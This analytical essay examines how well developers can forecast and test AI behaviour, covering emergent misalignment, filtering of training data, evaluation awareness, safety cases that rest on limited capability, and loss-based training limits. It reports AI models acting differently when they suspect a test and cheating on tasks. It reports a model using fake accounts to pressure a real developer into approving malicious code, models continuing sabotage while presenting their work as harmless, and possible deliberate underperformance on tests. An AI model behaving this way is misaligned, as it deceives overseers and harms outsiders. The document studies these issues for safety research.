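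Emergent misalignment is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied from question to question, but that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would suffer. They also tried different learning schedules and found no strong case of a model behaving better at a similar training loss. A developer who knew to look for the effect might therefore be able to forecast some of it, though few people would have thought to look before 2025.

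Further fine-tuning can suppress the behaviour, but the problem can remain hidden. In the persona study, fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples suppressed it, even when the examples came from a different subject. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Afterwards, only 0.1 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers added instructions that made the conversation look like a coding task, it again gave many bad answers to two of the eight questions.

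The persona study also reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after just five to ten steps of fine-tuning, even though the text was harmless and written by people.

All these experiments used fine-tuning, in which a model sees many similar examples in a row. Web collections probably contain plenty of insecure code too, but it is mixed with other text, and nobody has shown that it does the same damage there. The results are therefore better evidence about how training generalises than about the dangers of web text.

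### Removing a subject from the data

If a model's knowledge comes from its data, a developer should be able to keep the model from learning some things by leaving documents out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology relevant to bioweapons. They used a published multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different amounts of filtering.

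The filter first checked each document against a list of keywords. About 92 percent of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training data. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. In a milder version, used only for the final stage of pretraining, a small model reviewed the flagged documents and put some back, so the filter removed about 5 percent of that stage's documents instead of 9 percent. These reviews took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

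Ignorance was hard to measure because someone who always picked the longest answer on the original test would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

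The team then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the models. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and a few hundred steps of further training can typically undo them. One safeguard in the study quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models still did poorly on the missing subject after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't a huge amount of training for a determined attacker, but they think finding enough good data could be a serious obstacle.

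A filter can't stop someone from supplying the missing knowledge when they use the model. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, although the person using it could often find them too. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes harmful text helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

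This is still one of the most encouraging results in the field for prediction. Developers can't use a scaling law to predict which subjects the next model will know, but if they remove a subject from the training data, they can predict before training that the model will know very little about it. This works only if the knowledge is in documents that a filter can recognise. The evidence also comes from one subject and fairly small models, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect behaviour in ways that standard tests don't measure.

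The researchers also wrote false documents about the removed subject and added them to the training data, expecting this to make the models even less capable. Instead, fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test. Even though they had chosen every document themselves, they often got the opposite of what they expected.

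### Removing a skill

Skills may be harder to remove than facts. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and promised to let anyone download its parameters by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot also trained a version without those cuts, which solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

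The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. British and American government testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at this kind of work. The US standards agency NIST reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

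One explanation for the small effect is that hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A model that can understand a large program and find its bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It probably retained whatever the base had learned about hacking during pretraining. A fair test would filter the pretraining data too, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but nobody has published one for hacking at this scale.

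### When bad data helps

Removing bad text can also make a model harder to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, the collection of cleaned web pages. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, until it made up as much as 25 percent of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. An automatic tool rated the models' writing on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic:

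| Method of correction | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak adjustment of internal activity as the model writes | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after correction by any of these methods it was less toxic. Li and colleagues think this is because a model trained on many toxic posts represents toxicity more distinctly from other ideas, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. Their measurements of the models' internal activity support this. When they adjusted that activity, however, the benefit peaked at around 10 percent 4chan text and then shrank.

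The models were very small, with two training runs for each mixture, and the best proportion of 4chan data could easily be different for a large model. But the result is evidence against judging a data set by its number of objectionable documents. The 4chan mixture contains many more of them than C4, yet it produced the better model after post-training.

The finding seems to conflict with the success of the biology filter, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest how both results could hold. Specific scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the knowledge. Toxicity is a tendency that doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may need to recognise it to avoid it. The researchers present this as speculation, but their tests give it some support, because models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content weren't consistently better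 at resisting attempts to undo their safety training.

### Where the surprises come from

Some of these surprises come from the breadth of the data, and a narrower collection would prevent them. Nobody trained Anthropic's early models specifically to predict who would reoffend, and the ability probably came from ordinary text about people, crime and courts. Reading every document wouldn't have revealed it, because no single document contained it. A developer could avoid such abilities by training only on chemistry papers, for example, but would lose most of what makes a general-purpose model worth building.

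Inspecting the data would prevent a different group of problems. Someone who looked in the right place could have found the planted documents or the hateful captions before training began. The critics are largely right about these problems, and scale probably makes them worse, because collections are growing far beyond what people can read while the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor has so far stayed about the same. Better filters and documentation would help, as would publishing more about the training data than the summary EU law requires.

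Neither remedy would have prevented emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code. The data were narrow, and the researchers knew what they contained. The same is true of the false biology documents. Breadth may still play some part, because a model might need training on text about many kinds of people before it can adopt the character of a bad one. But nobody foresaw how the model would generalise from its examples, and researchers found out by training it and asking it questions on other subjects.

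## Can tests after training catch what forecasts missed?

Nobody foresaw how training on insecure code would affect a model, but researchers discovered the effect by asking the model a few open-ended questions. If testing always worked that well, forecasts would matter much less.

Testers need to measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, since a model might be able to break into a company's network but never do so unless someone asks. They can underestimate its abilities if they fail to bring out a skill, and misjudge its behaviour if it acts differently when a situation looks like a test.

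### Why a test score is only a minimum

When a model fails to solve a problem, testers can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or they asked in the wrong way. If the model didn't cheat and hadn't seen the answers, its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, which better elicitation can raise.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and people testing it on maths usually asked it to give the answer straight away. In January 2022, Wei and several colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps. The model writes out its own steps before answering, and can use each one when it predicts the next. On a standard set of maths word problems, the method raised PaLM's score from 18 to 57 percent without changing its parameters.

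Testers who saw a low score in 2020 could not have known that a better prompt existed. Trying that prompt on small models might have discouraged them, because in Wei's catalogue of emergent abilities it starts to help with maths problems only in models trained with about 40 percent of the compute used for GPT-3.

The number of attempts matters too. One of the simulated cyberattacks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as a test is called Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress. If attempts are independent, the chance of missing an ability completely is:

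| True success rate per attempt | One attempt fails | Ten attempts all fail | A hundred attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 3% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

So the models that failed ten times might still succeed on another attempt. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so it makes sense to count more than the first attempt. Several tests in Epoch AI's review count only one attempt, while in OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, a model gets credit if any of 16 attempts works.

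Testers also have to decide how long to let a model work. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), performance was still improving when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Someone who let the same model use more tokens could probably get better results. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the results are a lower bound on the model's abilities only under those conditions, and it may not be able to attack a well-defended network.

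A developer needs an upper bound on a model's abilities to decide that it is safe because it is too weak to do harm. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for one in June by running Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper bound without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it needed something like a forecast to interpret its measurements, and drew on past trends and some extra information from Anthropic as well as the tests.

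Anthropic had a similar problem by August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to still show which was stronger.

### The jump in hacking ability

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Sceptics suspected the claims were exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe had followed its launch.

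Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, a model that good would have been due around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

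Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved during its development. That copy was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Models also scored near the maximum on many of the tests, which hid the difference until researchers released harder ones. A developer that tests an unfinished model and then keeps training it can't assume the result still holds.

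It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and spending that much on a search with older models might have turned up many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

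The jump in Mythos's hacking skills may have been foreseeable. Models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a notable step up in February 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos doesn't break the trend once you allow for the time that had passed and for developers' renewed ability to make models bigger, although he regards that ability as effectively a break in the trend itself.

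AISI, which had been tracking AI's hacking abilities closely, estimated in November 2025 that they were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster estimate. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

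The case is fairly encouraging for testing. Anthropic recognised the model's hacking ability before any general release, and AISI also found that it was better at hacking than earlier models. But hacking was already widely considered one of the main dangerous abilities to test for, and more than a dozen tests were devoted to it. Success here is therefore weak evidence that testers would notice an ability nobody had thought to look for.

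### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The model may mention its suspicion in the reasoning it writes before answering, or researchers may be able to detect it only by examining the model's internal activity. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

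The 96 percent figure measures suspicion, and a suspicious model may still behave normally. A model that was just as suspicious in ordinary use would also have trouble telling it from a test. To interpret the tests, researchers need to know how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is in a test. Test results for a model with perfect evaluation invariance would be trustworthy even if it recognised every test.

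Anthropic had an investigator with access to Mythos 5.2's internal activity review transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape its choices. The score was high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

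In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so the newer model seems both better behaved and more responsive to signs of a test. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task and only a couple of days' work.

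Such a response makes it hard to tell how much a new model has improved. In a hypothetical example, one model breaks the rules in 40 percent of test scenarios and its successor in only 4 percent. The added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating roughly fivefold. If the successor recognised every scenario as a test and responded as strongly, it would break the rules about 20 percent of the time when it didn't suspect a test. That would be half the older model's rate, rather than the tenth measured in testing.

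In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

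Even if Mythos 5 thought the people were simulated, that doesn't excuse its behaviour. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned this way, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves more caution, since a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well.

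The incident also weakens the assumption that a developer can train first and test later with little risk, because the test itself put an outsider in danger.

Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help in catching bad behavior. In AISI's experiments on cheating, models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. Another AISI study gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage research. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The rate was 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers don't know why the models differed.

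One remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where at least some of the work is real. Neither approach removes the problem, because tests must become more convincing as models get better at detecting them, and monitoring real work may catch harm only after it has begun.

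### Safe because it isn't capable enough

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The report also lists limitations, including that abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

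METR published a review of that argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

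The review was relatively lightweight. Its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Arguing that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has the advantage of not requiring anyone to trust the model. If a model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, its behaviour in tests matters much less. But the argument requires an upper bound on the model's ability, which METR's own tests had failed to establish for Mythos 5 in June, and a model could in principle do badly in a test on purpose.

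The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with every generation. In its review of Anthropic's first risk report, METR (2025) accepted that the risk of sabotage was low partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave some weight to the fact that people had been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release one.

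By November, the limits on capability looked less secure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Could any amount of testing be enough?

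In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an early 2025 essay for Scientific American, University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that the effort is hopeless.

1. People can give a language model an unlimited number of prompts and put it in an unlimited number of situations.
2. Researchers can test only a tiny share of them. In particular, no model has ever had power over humanity, so nobody has tested how one would use it.
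3. Any record of good behaviour fits infinitely many rules that the model might have learned, including rules that lead to bad behaviour later.
4. Testing therefore can't show which rule a model has learned until it is too late.

Arvan's example compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Until that moment, a model would behave identically under either rule. The date has passed with no such takeover, but the same argument can be made with a later date. He thinks research on models' internal workings has the same problem, since it too examines only some situations.

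The third step is logically correct, but it applies to everything. Philosophers have known a version of it since Nelson Goodman's work on induction in the 1950s. Every emerald anyone has seen fits the rule "emeralds are green" and also the rule "emeralds are green until next year and then blue". Similarly, a bridge that has held every load so far fits the rule "the bridge will hold until next year and then fail". Engineers still open bridges after a finite number of tests, and they are usually right to.

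Arvan's own solution depends on the same kind of inference. He wants to control AI the way societies control people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. Relying on deterrence means assuming that those who responded to it in the past will keep responding, and no finite record can prove that either.

Partial evidence can also be precise. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.1 percent of the time in similar situations. That may be good enough for a tool that summarises documents, but it isn't for an action that could cause a catastrophe, because a rate just under 0.1 percent would still mean nearly a thousand failures in a million uses.

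The calculation assumes that later situations will resemble the ones tested, which is harder to establish for AI than for bridges. Engineers know enough about how steel fails to rule out, without testing, that a bridge will hold until some arbitrary date and then collapse. They can also test it with a heavier load than it will ever carry in use, and steel can't detect an inspection. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a model learns, and they can't safely rehearse giving one control of a power grid. Models also often detect signs that they are being tested.

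Testers also can't dismiss every strange conditional rule as too unlikely to matter. The models in Souly's backdoor experiments learned such a rule, though they learned it from documents planted for that purpose. Arvan shows that harmful rules are compatible with the evidence, not that training is likely to produce them.

His argument also depends less on scale than he suggests. He calls scale the basic issue and cites the 1.75 trillion parameters he attributes to ChatGPT, but people can also type endless prompts into a tiny model, and its past responses would fit endless rules too. Tests give better evidence that size matters, because stronger models are more likely to score near the maximum and, recently, to detect that they are being tested.

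The engineering reply also has a weakness, because engineers rely on partial evidence under standards that took decades of failures to develop, and AI safety has no equivalent standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on companies' alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

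Engineers who can't verify a part usually add something to limit the damage if it fails, such as a fuse or a second brake. Arvan's call to police AI systems instead of trusting them is similar, and it doesn't depend on his stronger claim that we can learn nothing from tests.

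## Could limits on training be set by a model's loss?

Developers who can't be sure what a finished model will do could agree to limit training until they are better at checking. To set the limit, they would need a measure of a model's strength that doesn't depend on having the right tests. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss and published OpenAI's figures, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and three objections.

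### What came with each level of loss

OpenAI tested its base models (pretrained but not yet post-trained) on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. It reported their log-perplexity, another name for loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes as the usual method. One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability the model gave the right token.

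| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | The start of the chart |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", unnamed |

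A small improvement in loss can make a model much better at predicting code, because the improvement applies to every token and adds up over a passage. Between GPT-4 and the model that began producing new mathematics, the number of equally likely choices per token fell only from about 2.5 to 2.1. Over 100 tokens of code, an improvement in loss of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the newer model typically gives the actual passage e^15, or about three million, times the probability that GPT-4 gives it. This calculation doesn't show which abilities will come with the improvement.

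The last column supports Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, because OpenAI filled in the rows above the bottom one after seeing what the models could do. For the bottom row, Pachocki gives a range of losses but doesn't name an ability. That forecast would be hard to disprove, since almost any impressive result at 0.69 would fit it.

Even the date when a model would reach a given loss is uncertain. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the faster pace, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower pace, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68. The chart plots loss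 against time, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. Raschka says he would still like to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

### How a limit would work

As Kaplan summarises the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

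Suppose the companies agreed on a loss limit of 0.70. A company planning a training run would use a scaling law to predict its final loss and, if the prediction was 0.68, make the run smaller or postpone it. It would also measure the loss during the run and stop if the model reached 0.70 earlier than predicted. Meanwhile, its researchers would improve monitoring until they reached a milestone, such as catching 99 percent of the sabotage attempts that testers had planted. The companies would then move to a lower limit with a harder milestone.

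According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, Pachocki chose loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, and might warn of abilities that nobody has measured yet. Another reason is that developers can measure it before the RL stage begins, when some of the risk may arise.

A limit based on loss could also let a company know whether a training run was likely to break the rule before paying for it, because loss is the one result that developers can forecast fairly well. Nobody would have to list the dangerous abilities in advance. But somebody would still have to choose the limit without knowing what abilities might appear just beyond it, and Yudkowsky's complaint applies to that choice. Spacing the limits closely would help, because developers would stop and check more often, though an ability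 could still appear between two limits.

Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki names neither a limit nor a milestone, and that it's unclear who would verify that companies were complying. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, but that doesn't make the proposal company policy. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one such measure, but says it misses at least half the picture because it covers only pretraining.

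### Gains that loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection concerns the missing half. A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't register anything a model gains from RL. To show how much this matters, he compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
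|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

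Anthropic's newest figures also show an unreleased model from August 2026 with a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). A loss limit of 0.24 on that scale would have stopped the unreleased model and allowed Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 scored higher.

Outsiders can't check these scores. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, explains that Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal tests and isn't directly comparable with the public one. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's version but 164 on the public index, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. That could easily distort a comparison between the companies, but it matters less for the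 objection, which compares OpenAI's models with each other.

Public data also show that the rate at which loss fell did not predict how quickly capabilities improved. The best score on the public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which links the change to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss was barely changing then. Mowshowitz notes that the company's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In 2026, loss began falling about seven times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, 机器之心 reports.

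The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist adds, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once on the index, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale RL on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the biggest changes of pace on the index so far came from a stage of training that a limit on loss would not restrict. But Anthropic's loss also fell substantially between early 2025 and spring 2026, so better pretraining could explain part of its speed-up.

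Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on loss would slow progress. It uses data from 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's public index score from its base model's loss and its release date. For models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress (likely range 35 to 75 percent) would have continued if loss had stayed constant.

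Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, which he says is far from certain. None of the companies behind these models was working under a cap. A capped company would have more reason to look for gains elsewhere, and might find them faster. Still, he says that halving the speed would be better than nothing and may even be the right amount of slowing.

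Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed stronger AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. He wrote when progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing. Since then, the loss of OpenAI's models has started falling quickly again, so a rule that ignored pretraining would now also miss a lot of progress.

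### The same loss from different data

Training data, like RL, can make two models with equal loss differ. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) plotted models' loss on one body of text against their loss on other texts and on downstream tasks. Models trained on the same data fell along roughly the same line, even when they differed in size, training settings or design. Changing the training data shifted the line.

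So loss tracks ability well only while the training data stay the same. A developer can use one line to predict how much a model will improve on a task when its loss falls by a given amount, but that line no longer applies once the data change. Lourie's team found the same problem with the conversation test CoQA, where the text they used to measure loss determined which of two training datasets was better.

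Two companies could each train a model to a loss of 0.75 on a shared sample of code, one using mostly code and the other mostly scientific papers. Under the limit, the two models would count as equally strong, even though the second reached that loss with much less code and probably contains far more scientific knowledge.

Real companies change their data all the time, and the philosopher Toby Ord raised one of his doubts about OpenAI's chart for this reason. OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on it could have fallen faster than their general ability rose. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's broader concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

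Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the 52 percent estimate barely changed. Results were less consistent across individual data sets than across the three mixtures. But he tested open models from other companies, so he can't rule out that OpenAI's change of data changed the shape of the company's curve.

Anthropic's loss curve is a rough second check. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Its strongest unreleased model, from November, was at 0.225, so the pace since April has been about twice as fast. That is much less than the sevenfold change at OpenAI, which METR calculated without OpenAI's unreleased model. The difference is a reason not to apply the sevenfold figure to the whole field, though OpenAI's acceleration may still be real,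 because OpenAI may have been further behind in pretraining.

Another problem is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, each with a total error of 900, but the first model's tokenizer splits the code into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 900. The first model has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second has a loss of 1.00, because its tokens are longer and each is harder to guess. This 0.10 difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

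If GPT-4o's tokenizer produces fewer tokens for the same code, the chart makes GPT-4o look weaker than it is. An uncorrected tokenizer change might hide some progress in 2024, but it couldn't have caused the steep fall in 2026.

Comparing companies' losses is harder still. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic's 0.225 therefore can't be read as better than OpenAI's 0.732. Researchers can remove the effect of the tokenizer, and Taylor and McCoy propose one method in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Ivanov's project shows that an evaluator can test many companies' models on the same text, chosen to be too recent for any of them to have seen in training. For closed models, the evaluator would need access to the base model, since customers normally get only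 the finished product.

Mowshowitz would at first accept scores that can't be compared across companies, because he cares most about how each company's loss changes over time. Such scores would be enough for a company's own limits, but a common limit needs a way to tell whether two companies have reached the same point.

### How to make a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily raise its measured loss without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心's account, a developer could change how the learning rate declines near the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective that pulls the model slightly away from predicting text. It could also use a different training method, such as text diffusion, where loss means something else, or leave the test text in a different format from the training data.

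A limit would give developers a new reason to prefer the choices that push loss up. They could do this without setting out to cheat, because each of these choices can also have an ordinary technical reason. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from changing it.

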